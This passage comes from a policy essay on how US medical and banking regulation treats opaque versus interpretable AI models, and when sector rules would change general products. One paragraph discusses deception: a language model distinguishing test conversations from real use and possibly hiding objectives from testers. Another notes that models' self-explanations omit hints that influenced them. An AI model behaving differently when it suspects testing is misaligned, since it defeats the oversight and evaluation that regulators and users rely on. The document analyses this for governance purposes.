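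*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance that does not bind companies or the agency, explains how FDA interprets the conditions. The current version, dated 29 January, slightly corrects the one published on 6 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA made the January revisions without seeking public comment and that its then commissioner, Marty Makary, presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". FDA now says, for example, that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

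To satisfy the review condition, FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, and show the doctor the facts about the patient that bear on the advice. Two of the agency's own examples, one exempt and one not, show where it draws the line:

| What the doctor can see | Treatment options for kidney failure (exempt) | Follow-up after a mammogram (a device) |
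|---|---|---|
| Information about the patient | The diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics used, and a notice if expected information is missing | Too little to tell which parts of the record or the radiologist's report the software considers |
| Source of the advice | Named practice guidelines and the clinical studies behind them | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, without details such as the patients' breast density or ethnicity |
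| Reason for this patient's advice | How the patient's details match the criteria in the guidelines | Nothing about which variables had most influence |

A kidney specialist who doubts a recommendation can check the guideline to see whether the patient meets its criteria. But a doctor using the mammogram tool might see a suggestion for an extra ultrasound and not know whether the patient's age, her family history or something irrelevant in her record prompted it.

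The maker of the mammogram tool could fix most of this with better documents. Showing which variables mattered is harder. If the model were a scorecard, the maker could print it, but a neural network would probably require explanation software, which Rudin considers unreliable. FDA does not prescribe a method, but the exemption gives developers a commercial reason to choose a readable model, because doing so could let them avoid a device application.

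The incentive is limited, though. A developer that fails the review condition can still seek clearance, as the X-ray company did. A readable model may also fail for other reasons. FDA would not enforce device rules against a calculator that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same calculator would be a device if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours, because the agency reasons that people rely too much on automated advice when they have no time to consider anything else.

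The example of a sepsis alarm fails for the same reason. Bayesian Health (2026) says that in May it obtained the first FDA clearance for software that continuously monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and that the FDA had not historically overseen such tools. The company benefits if its rivals look unregulated, but if it is right, some developers had neither a readable model nor a clearance.

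### Language models, with and without clearance

By October 2026 FDA had probably cleared at least one product that includes a large language model, although the sources conflict. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that it had clearance for the first medical software to use patient-facing language models, but The Medical Futurist states that no authorised device used generative AI or a language model as of September. UpDoc's claim is specific, and making it falsely would be a serious legal risk. FDA also describes its public list as incomplete. However, UpDoc's announcement is a press release and does not make clear which functions FDA reviewed. The agency may have assessed the software's dosing decisions more closely than its conversations.

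As UpDoc describes it, the product resembles the guarded drone controller in aviation. If a diabetic patient's blood sugar gradually rises, the software adjusts the insulin dose within limits that a physician has approved, orders a follow-up test and records what it did. The limits are imposed from outside the language model, and neither they nor the record require anyone to inspect the model's internals.

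Other generative products are still awaiting a decision. *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that Cognita and Aidoc each obtained a Breakthrough designation for software that drafts chest X-ray reports. This designation helps companies through development and review but does not permit them to sell the software. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes chest X-ray software that obtained 510(k) clearance in September. Its developers derived it from a foundation model, a large model adaptable to many tasks. A company can thus start from a broad model and still submit a narrow product for clearance.

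General chatbots reach far more people without meeting device requirements, because intended use depends mainly on what the seller claims. A patient can paste laboratory results into a chatbot and ask whether to change a dose. A company that sold the same model for that purpose would be selling a device, since FDA treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device. A developer that sells a general assistant and warns users not to treat its answers as medical advice has claimed no medical purpose. FDA has said little about where the boundary lies. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists consumer-facing tools among the subjects missing from the January revision.

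Doctors can also consult a chatbot, because the FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. A company that markets a language model to doctors as a clinical tool may try to qualify for the exemption by showing the guideline behind each recommendation and the patient details that match it. A doctor could check such advice without knowing how the model produced it. A model's explanation of its own reasoning is less useful, since researchers have found that models often leave out hints that influenced their answers.

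Developers want to keep this freedom. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model providers, asks FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) not to count software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition. Some developers of medical products may also get more freedom. A Yesil Science blog post, *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), reports that the US government is letting medical AI reach patients before its makers prove it safe, but this needs better confirmation.

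### Can proof of accuracy replace explanation?

The FDA's practice of clearing opaque models has philosophical support. In a 2019 essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors have often used treatments without being able to explain them. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not fully understand how lithium affects mood. Plausible theories about how a treatment works have also turned out to be wrong. London thought it better to ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate in its intended use. For example, if an opaque model misses five of every hundred cancers and a readable one misses eight, a hospital that insists on the readable model will miss three more cancers per hundred.

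The best reply is that the comparison with drugs works only if AI devices get evidence like that for drugs. Aspirin and lithium have been through many trials, but Shroff's figures suggest that only about one AI device in forty has even a registered prospective trial. A model's accuracy can also depend on local patients and equipment, as with the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", whereas a pill's chemistry is the same in every hospital. Inspecting the model is one way to find such a dependence before patients are harmed. London could answer that testing in each hospital would also find it, and it would, but somebody would have to require the tests. The trade-off also disappears wherever a readable model is just as accurate, as Rudin reports for many tabular datasets.

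In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised the explanation software added to opaque medical models. A typical program colours the part of an X-ray that influenced the network most. The coloured area may cover part of a lung, the edge of the heart and a shadow, and the doctor still can't tell which of them mattered. Doctors may assume that the network responded to whatever they would have noticed themselves. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommended thorough validation, including on data from other institutions, and warned against requiring explanations for clinical use.

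This argument is persuasive about added explanations but does not apply to the readable models that Rudin recommends. Her advice is harder to follow for X-rays than for loan applications, though, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) prefer validation when explanation is too costly, but they would still require developers to invest in explanation where its cost is reasonable and its benefits are significant.

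### Permission without explanation

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that both sides are often answering the wrong question, because knowing how a system works does not settle whether a particular hospital should be allowed to use it for a particular task. They accept that evidence about a model's internals can be valuable, but they define the fallacy as making this evidence the decisive condition for use.

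One of their reasons is that a model can be good at one task and poor at a similar one, so permission should cover a specific use rather than a model in general. They cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. They also compare AI with surgeons, whom society licenses without a theory of how their brains work, relying on exams, supervised practice, monitoring and the threat of losing their licence. Finally, they cite a clinical experiment in which information about hazards was detectable inside a language model 53 percentage points more often than the model's answers reflected it. Understanding the model's internals therefore did not mean being able to correct its output.

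They propose six requirements for each use: a defined scope, outputs that somebody can check, monitoring, a named person or organisation responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each requirement *i* scores 1 if the deployment *d* meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall result is the lowest score:

$$VC_{\min}(d) = \min_{i} v_i(d)$$

Suppose a hospital's X-ray reader meets five of the six requirements but fails the one on monitoring. Under Konrad and colleagues' rule, the hospital could not use it because its lowest score is 0, even though its average is 0.83. They cite a review that found a prospective study for monitoring after release in the documents of only 62 of 692 FDA-authorised AI devices, and they say that such a gap would block authorisation. Their rule would therefore stop many existing medical products without requiring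 anyone to inspect a model.

Much of this is sensible, but the evidence against inspectable designs is weaker than it looks. The 53-point gap comes from attempts to understand and correct an ordinary language model after training. Researchers might have more success with a model designed from the start to be editable, although nobody has shown this for a large general model.

The larger difficulty is deception, because outside checks assume that a system behaves in tests as it will in use. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling test conversations from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. They concede that looking inside a model may be the most direct way to detect hidden objectives, but still oppose requiring it in every case. That seems right for a lung-nodule detector, which has little opportunity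 to deceive its testers. The risk is greater for a frontier model that gives medical advice, so inspection might have to be one of the required checks.

### What FDA may ask of frontier developers

In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA (2026) describes a "competency assessment" it is considering for generative devices, inspired by how physicians train and qualify. A developer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in a clinical setting. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) quotes the agency's observation that clinicians do not undergo "exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter". FDA would set its demands by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, neither of which depends on whether anyone can inspect the model.

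The paper sets no requirements, and the lawyers writing for Mondaq think such an approach would almost certainly need new legislation. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be held accountable for the safety and performance of these devices (Vaidya 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

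In the paper, FDA raises the possibility that a device maker may have to monitor the foundation model underlying its product, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This could affect frontier developers directly. A company that builds on another developer's chatbot cannot write a reliable change control plan if the chatbot changes without notice, so it would want a fixed version, test results and advance warning of updates. A frontier developer could supply all of these to medical customers without changing the model's architecture.

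On the four-depth scale, American medical rules therefore work mainly at depth 4, through test evidence and documents, and at depth 3, through a doctor's review or limits on what the software may do. The decision-support exemption creates weak pressure towards depth 2, because it makes a traceable guideline tool cheaper to bring to market than an opaque one. None of the rules reaches depth 1. Konrad and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the EU's AI Act, which relies on risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring for high-risk systems. A hospital that wanted a readable frontier model would have to ask for one itself, because its regulator does not require one.

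## Do lenders and banks have to use models that can be explained?

American lenders must explain each refusal of credit, but no federal rule requires them to use a model that people can understand. The right to an explanation comes from consumer law, which applies to every lender, including those that are not banks. Separate guidance on model risk is meant to protect banks from errors in their models. US regulators rewrote that guidance in April 2026 and excluded chatbots from it.

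### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, normally give a lender 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to write that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

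The commentary also describes how to find the reasons in a scorecard. One accepted method is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, and report the factors where the applicant did worst by comparison. Suppose the bank with the three-line scorecard accepts anyone with 1 point or fewer. A woman applies with a missed payment, debts above half her income and six years at her address.

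| Factor | Her points | Average points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment in the past two years | 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Debts above half of yearly income | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Ten years at the same address | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Her total is 3, so the bank refuses her. The notice lists the missed payment first, then her debts, and perhaps her length of residence. Anyone who has the card and the averages can redo the arithmetic.

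Some lenders use boosted trees instead. A boosted-tree model adds up many small decision trees, often hundreds, and the training algorithm builds each one to correct the errors of those before it. A toy version needs only two:

- Tree 1 adds 1.2 for a missed payment and nothing otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds nothing if debts are below half of income. If they are above it, the tree adds 1.6 for someone with a missed payment and 0.4 for someone without.

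The same woman scores 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8, and the bank refuses anyone above 1.5. An applicant with neither problem would score 0, so the bank has to divide the 2.8 between her missed payment and her debts. The second tree combines the two, so the split depends on which one the bank adds first. Starting from 0, if the bank adds the missed payment first, the score rises by 1.2, and the debts then add 1.6. If it adds the debts first, they add 0.4, and the missed payment then adds 2.4. The main reason for the refusal is therefore her debts in the first order and the missed payment in the second.

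Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, settle the matter by averaging over every order:

$$\phi_{\text{missed}} = \frac{1.2 + 2.4}{2} = 1.8, \qquad \phi_{\text{debts}} = \frac{1.6 + 0.4}{2} = 1.0$$

The two values add up to exactly 2.8, and the missed payment is listed first on the notice. Twenty factors have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but Scott Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes these values for tree models without trying every order.

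This answers only part of Rudin's objection to explanation software. The Shapley values account for the whole score, whereas the approximations she criticised sometimes disagree with the model. But the ranking still depends on whom the lender chooses to compare the applicant with. If the lender compares the woman with someone who has the same debts but no missed payment (a score of 0.4), the missed payment accounts for the entire difference of 2.4 and the notice omits her debts. Yet reducing her debts would have lowered her score to 1.2, which was enough for her to be accepted.

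The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, has addressed such models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03 it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It added that lenders must be able to validate explanations that approximate a model, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. In Circular 2023-03 it warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on a sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop has to say more than "purchasing history". The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so the circulars may no longer be in force. The duty to give specific reasons doesn't depend on them, because Congress and Regulation B created it.

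The duty does influence how lenders build models. Developers can constrain boosted trees so that another missed payment never lowers the estimated risk, which makes the reasons for a decision easier to defend. Equifax, a credit bureau, sells a credit-scoring neural network with a similar constraint, so it can give a reason for each low score. These are small architectural changes to specialised products, at depth 2 in the earlier list.

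Loan decisions made by a chatbot are harder to explain. If the woman's file includes a letter about a divorce and the chatbot recommends refusal, it can write four fluent reasons, but the bank has no good way to show that these are the factors that led to the recommendation. The bank can avoid this problem by using the chatbot only to extract her income and debts from the documents. An employee then checks the figures, and the scorecard makes the decision.

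### How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

If readable models predicted default badly, lenders would have a strong incentive to use opaque ones and explain them afterwards. The best-known test took place in 2018, when FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, ran an explainability challenge with Google and several universities. FICO supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit, with 23 columns of credit history. Entrants were supposed to build an opaque model that predicted who would fall seriously behind within two years, and then explain it.

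Rudin's team decided it did not need the opaque model. She and Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that deep neural networks and classical statistical models differed in accuracy by less than 1% on these data, which is within the margin of random error. The team submitted a model that scores each group of related columns and then combines those scores into one. A team from IBM won the main prize with a short set of readable rules.

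One dataset with 10,000 rows is weak evidence, but later comparisons support the same conclusion. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) tested the explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a curve for each column and a term for each of a few pairs of columns, then adds up their values. They reported its accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

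| Prediction task | Logistic regression (readable) | Explainable boosting machine (readable) | XGBoost, boosted trees (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, from census data | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Customers leaving a telecom company | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.828 |

These researchers were testing their own method, and none of the three tasks was predicting loan default. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025), who had less of a stake in the outcome, compared seven readable models of this additive kind with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. Across 68,500 training runs, they found no strict trade-off between performance and readability.

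Some evidence points the other way. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues predicted default on US mortgages better with a random forest, another opaque combination of trees, than with logistic regression. But logistic regression is a weak baseline, as the census row in the table shows. A more serious challenge may come from TabPFN, an opaque neural network that Noah Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They trained it on millions of artificial tables and reported that it beat tuned boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. If its advantage holds on real loan data, the accuracy gap between opaque and explainable models, which Rudin found negligible, could widen.

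A small gap in accuracy can matter to a lender. Suppose it makes 100,000 loans a year of $10,000 each and loses 60% of each loan that defaults. If an opaque model avoids one more default per thousand loans than an explainable one, the lender saves 100 × $6,000 = $600,000 a year. For a large bank, that is small compared with the cost of defending an opaque model to lawyers and examiners, but a lender with thinner margins might choose the opaque model.

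### Why the result does not extend to language

Readable models do well on credit tables partly because people have already done the difficult work of deciding what to record, such as "payments missed in the past two years". Each column has a meaning, its effect usually runs in one direction, and the columns interact only a little. A table with 23 columns has only 253 possible pairs, so an analyst can look at every pairwise interaction.

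Text has none of these advantages. An applicant's letter might say "I was late, not unable to pay" or "I was unable to pay, not late." A model that adds up points for each word must score these sentences equally because they contain the same words, although the second is much worse for a lender. Adding points for pairs of words would help, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and meaning often depends on more than two words and on their order. The network therefore has to learn its own intermediate concepts, which have no labels.

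The output is different too. A credit model returns one number that the bank can compare with what the borrower later did, while a chatbot returns paragraphs on any subject, often with no single correct answer to measure them against.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Banks also answer to supervisors for their models. The main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in 2011 and the FDIC, the deposit insurer, adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2.

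| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks addressed | All sizes, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Guidance on what banks "should" do | No enforceable standard, and no criticism merely for departing from it |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | As often as its risk warrants |
| Judging the design | Documents and evidence behind the method and the variables | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or benchmarking for others |
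| Vendor models | The bank should require evidence about the design from the vendor | The bank should understand the design, data and performance, even without the code |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

SR 11-7 was never law either, so the change in force is smaller than it looks, but banks still felt bound by it. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told the White House that the 2011 guidance suited modern AI badly and delayed useful tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies also reserved the right to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

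The Federal Reserve's guidance treats interpretability measures as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate, and benchmarking against other models as another. A bank could therefore run an opaque boosted-tree model on 50,000 past loans, with its old scorecard as the benchmark, show that the trees identify more of the defaults, and present this as part of its evidence for the model. The guidance does give simplicity some credit, since it treats a model's inherent risk as rising with its complexity. It excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical theory behind them, such as a loan officer's hand-written rule.

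The Federal Reserve also expects a bank that can't see the code of a vendor's model to compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes and monitor it over time. This requires loan records, but the vendor doesn't have to reveal its secrets. Banks may be able to get more information from vendors by contract.

The OCC also rescinded its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, a kind of model that people can read. National banks' duty to give reasons did not change.

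### Two kinds of model in one bank

Banks now use general models widely, mostly for tasks other than making credit decisions. JPMorgan gives about 200,000 employees access to outside developers' models through an internal portal, where they can draft and summarise documents. But in June 2026 Reuters reported that banks had moved on from virtual assistants to using AI for regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting, and that examiners had begun asking them to map their use of AI in lending (carried by CNA as *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not report how many lenders let a language model influence a decision.

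Banks still use conventional credit and market risk models most, according to Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*, a survey with Risk.net. They reported fewer AI and machine-learning models, although 28% of retail banks said these were their fastest-growing type. The survey did not separate chatbots from boosted trees, so it can't show how widely banks have adopted general-purpose models.

Wells Fargo is a fairly clear example of one bank working with both interpretable models and large language models. Its model-risk specialists, led by Agus Sudjianto, helped to develop PiML, a free toolbox for building and testing interpretable models, including the explainable boosting machine. The bank's customer assistant, Fargo, handled about 245 million interactions in 2024, according to VentureBeat. Fargo uses one of Google's language models to work out what a customer wants, and Google did not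 have to build a different model for this. The bank's own software first removes sensitive details from the customer's request, and the bank's systems carry out the task once the model has interpreted it.

Banks rarely publish their production models, so PiML's existence does not prove that Wells Fargo scores loans with readable models. But the arrangement is a small version of the two-tier market. The frontier developer pays nothing, not even the fixed cost of a second product line, because the bank builds the readable part itself.

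### Does the exclusion free general models or delay the rules?

The agencies explain the exclusion in a footnote to SR 26-2, where they call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". This could mean that general models are now unconstrained in banking, or that the agencies have only postponed stricter rules until they understand the technology.

Some of the evidence fits the first reading. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top bank supervisor, said in July that banks should be free to decide how best to use new technology (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*). In September the agencies proposed looser guidance on outside suppliers, again without enforceable standards. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* describes the proposal as a deregulatory action.

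But banks still face constraints when they use tools that the guidance does not cover. The same footnote tells them to apply their own risk management to those tools, and Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to address the risks. Regulation B applies to loan decisions regardless of the tool used to make them. According to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), another Reuters report, examiners want to hear from banks in October about what limits banks place on AI agents, whether banks can audit an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down.

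In April, the best evidence for the second reading was the agencies' promise to issue their request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) took this as a sign that formal guidance was coming, and noted that the OCC had listed lack of explainability as one of the difficulties with advanced AI.

The request had apparently not appeared by mid-November, so its questions are unknown. On 9 July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as a plan, and a review of recent regulation in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) does not mention it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations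 of banks' information technology, which touches on AI agents and frontier models.

A precedent should also lower expectations. In March 2021 the agencies asked banks how they used AI, how they governed it and whether they needed clearer rules (ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning* (2021)). WatersTechnology's *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported that some bankers feared a crackdown on models that are hard to explain. No rule restricting those models followed, and five years later the agencies loosened the guidance.

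Instead of the request, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examiners on 4 November. It begins to fill the gap left in April by covering generative and agentic AI, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". The OCC suggests matching controls to the consequences of a failure and to how independently the system acts. In one of its examples, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. This suggests that supervisors may not reward readable designs.

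The OCC's framework includes explainability as one of seven factors for sorting uses into four risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains that the OCC considers whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as notices of refusal. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the one below. The OCC also expects ordinary validation to fall short for general models, because their answers vary and vendors keep changing them. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, its suggestions include testing with hostile inputs, restricted permissions and advance notice from vendors of material changes. A developer could satisfy all of this with an end-to-end model.

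The framework is also lenient. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC writes mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an examiner can't issue a formal finding merely because a bank departs from the framework, although this limit doesn't cover breaches of consumer law. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

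The second reading is therefore closer to the truth, but the rules that seem to be coming concern permissions, monitoring and records, which are again depths 3 and 4. Political pressure could make them stricter. In October Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, urged regulators to drop recent limits on supervisory criticism, citing the risks of AI (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). If she succeeded, examiners could press banks harder about an agent's permissions or a missing shutdown switch, but they would still have no regulatory text favoring readable models over opaque ones.

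## When would a rule for one sector change a product sold to everyone?

No regulator in aviation, medicine or banking tells frontier developers how to build their main models. Even if one barred every opaque system from its sector, a developer could comply without changing the product it sells to everyone else. Whether it would rebuild that product depends mostly on costs, and a small calculation shows which ones matter.

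### A developer's choices

Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit *G* in the general market and could earn up to *R* in a regulated niche. If it gives everyone an inspectable design, it loses a share *p* of *G*, because some general customers leave for a more capable rival, pay less or cost more to serve. It could instead build a second, inspectable product line for the niche, which costs *F* a year. Or it could add a wrapper to its ordinary end-to-end model, which costs *c* and earns a share *w* of *R*, because the remaining buyers can't or won't use the wrapped model.

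The numbers in this table are invented: *G* = 100, *R* = 15, *F* = 5, *w* = 0.6 and *c* = 1.

| Response | Yearly profit | In the example | One inspectable design for everyone earns more if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the niche | *G* | 100 | *p* < *R*/*G* = 15% |
| Sell the ordinary model in a wrapper | *G* + *wR* − *c* | 108 | *p* < ((1 − *w*)*R* + *c*)/*G* = 7% |
| Run two product lines | *G* + *R* − *F* | 110 | *p* < *F*/*G* = 5% |
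| Sell everyone one inspectable design | (1 − *p*)*G* + *R* | 115 − 100*p* | |

The last column comes from comparing profits. For instance, one design earns more than two lines if (1 − *p*)*G* + *R* > *G* + *R* − *F*, which simplifies to *pG* < *F*.

The developer would choose the single design only if it earns more than every alternative, which requires a penalty under 5%. At 3% it earns 112, enough to be chosen. At 10% it earns 105, which is more than the developer would earn by ignoring the niche but less than it would earn with either a wrapper or a second line. If the second line costs only 1, two lines earn 114, and the developer would rebuild its main product only if the penalty were below 1%.

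Because *R* cancels, a bigger niche does not make a developer more willing to replace two lines with one. If the niche doubled to 30, the limit would still be 5%. Smith's multi-billion-dollar industry for interpretable models could therefore emerge without changing the general chatbot.

Stricter rules have a limited effect for the same reason. If the regulator rejected every wrapped model (*w* = 0), the wrapper would drop out of the comparison, but the limit would still be 5% because of the second line. Lenient rules have a larger effect. If wrapped models could win 95% of the niche, the penalty would have to stay below 1.75%. American medical and banking rules look closer to this case.

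The penalty *p* measures lost business, which can be much larger than a gap in test scores. If customers switch easily, a model that is 1% worse might lose 5% of its general profit and use up the whole allowance. Nobody has good figures for this loss, and existing comparisons of inspectable and end-to-end designs measure capability rather than lost profit. The penalty could also be negative if general customers valued a readable model or if its developer found it easier to repair. The developer would then have reason to adopt it even without regulated buyers.

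When all the large firms accept the same burden, none of them loses customers to the others. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives the example of the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other big companies applied worldwide. A rule for hospitals would not have this effect, since every rival could still sell an opaque model to customers outside hospitals.

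### Why a second line is usually cheap

*F* includes only the extra cost of keeping two products. The expense of preparing an FDA application, for example, does not count if the developer would also have to submit one for the single design.

The remaining cost is small when the niche needs only a narrow model. A loan scorecard fits on a page, and a computer can train an explainable boosting machine on a table of loans in minutes. Even Smith's medical-imaging networks would cost far less to train than a frontier model. The domain experts that Rudin describes may cost more than the computing, but hiring a few dozen of them would do little to reduce a company's profits from a general chatbot.

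*F* would be large if the niche needed a general model. A hospital might want a readable system that can discuss any patient, read any letter and answer questions about any drug. A developer would then have to train a second model on the scale of its flagship. If this raised *F* to 20, two lines would earn 95, less than the developer would make by ignoring the hospital, so a second line would no longer be a serious alternative. The wrapper would still be one, and it would cap the acceptable penalty at 7%.

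The strong claim therefore requires a niche that needs broad capability, where a small model can't provide it and a wrapped one isn't acceptable. Few of the uses described so far in aviation, medicine and finance meet all three conditions. Wrapped networks are not accepted for some roles in critical aircraft software, but that software doesn't need a general model. Banks do need one for drafting and summarising, but they accept it with ordinary controls.

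Specialist firms can also take part of the niche. If they won half, the frontier developer's *R* would fall to 7.5. A wrapper would then earn 103.5 and a second line 102.5, so the penalty for a single design would have to stay below 4%.

The variation that most favours spillover is a larger number of niches, each with its own demands. Suppose the 15 is spread over three sectors and each needs a separate product line costing 1. The three extra lines cost 3, so the limit rises from 1% to 3%. Ten such sectors would raise it to 10%, but a single wrapper serving them all would then be the better alternative and hold the limit at 7%. For more sectors to help, one inspectable design would also have to satisfy them all, which would be difficult because an aviation engineer wants traceable code, a doctor wants to see the guideline behind a recommendation and a lender wants reasons for a refusal.

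### How large are the regulated markets?

Official statistics do not separate regulated AI sales from general ones. The nearest substitute is the European Commission's 2021 estimate, cited by Siegmann and Anderljung, that 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk under its proposed AI Act. If spending followed the same proportions, *R* would be 5–18% of *G*, so the hypothetical 15% is near the top of the range.

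A rule that applied only in Europe would have much less influence. The same report cites estimates by the market-research firm IDC that AI spending in 2021 was about $85 billion worldwide and $17 billion in Europe. High-risk uses in Europe would then have been worth $0.85–2.55 billion, about 1–3% of the world total. Even a developer with no other way to serve those customers would not give up more than about 3% of its general business for them.

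These figures are weak. The Commission counted systems, and a system that screens job applicants for a small firm may bring in far less money than one that writes software for thousands of engineers. IDC measured spending rather than profit. Its European total includes countries outside the EU, such as Norway and Switzerland, and the estimates date from before ChatGPT. Siegmann and Anderljung say no highly rigorous estimate of the EU market exists, and they put its share of the world total at no less than 15% in one place and at 5–20% in another. The high-risk category also includes hiring tools and border control, and buyers there may never ask for a readable model.

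Microsoft told investors in January 2025 that its AI business had passed an annual revenue rate of $13 billion. FICO reported about $920 million in revenue from credit scores in its 2024 financial year. HeartFlow, which sells AI software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from scans, had revenue of about $126 million in 2024. As a rough comparison, FICO's credit score revenue was about 7% of Microsoft's annual AI revenue rate, and HeartFlow's revenue was about 1%.

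None of these figures is a clean measure of *G* or *R*. Microsoft's total includes sales to banks and hospitals and will have changed a great deal since. FICO's income depends heavily on its established place in American mortgage lending, which a frontier developer couldn't simply take over. Still, the comparison suggests that a single regulated product is small beside the general market, and that spillover would have to depend on something other than the regulated market's size.

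### When a firm can't split its product

Lawyers have studied a larger version of this decision. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, explained why companies often follow EU rules in countries that don't require them to. She calls this the Brussels effect, and in *Exporting Standards* (2014) she sets out five conditions for it. A sector regulator meets them less fully than the EU does:

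| Condition | The EU | A regulator of aviation, medicine or finance |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Few producers can afford to give up about 500 million consumers | A frontier developer could give up cockpit software and lose little |
| Capacity to enforce | EU bodies can exclude products and impose heavy fines | Strong for aircraft and medical devices, weaker for general chatbots that claim no medical purpose |
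| Preference for strict rules | Often the strictest rules in the world | Close to requiring readable designs only for critical aircraft software |
| Targets that cannot move | Consumers stay in Europe | Patients, passengers and borrowers stay too, though an AI firm may be able to leave |
| Non-divisibility | Separate versions are impossible or cost too much | Usually absent, because a niche product can be separate from the general one |

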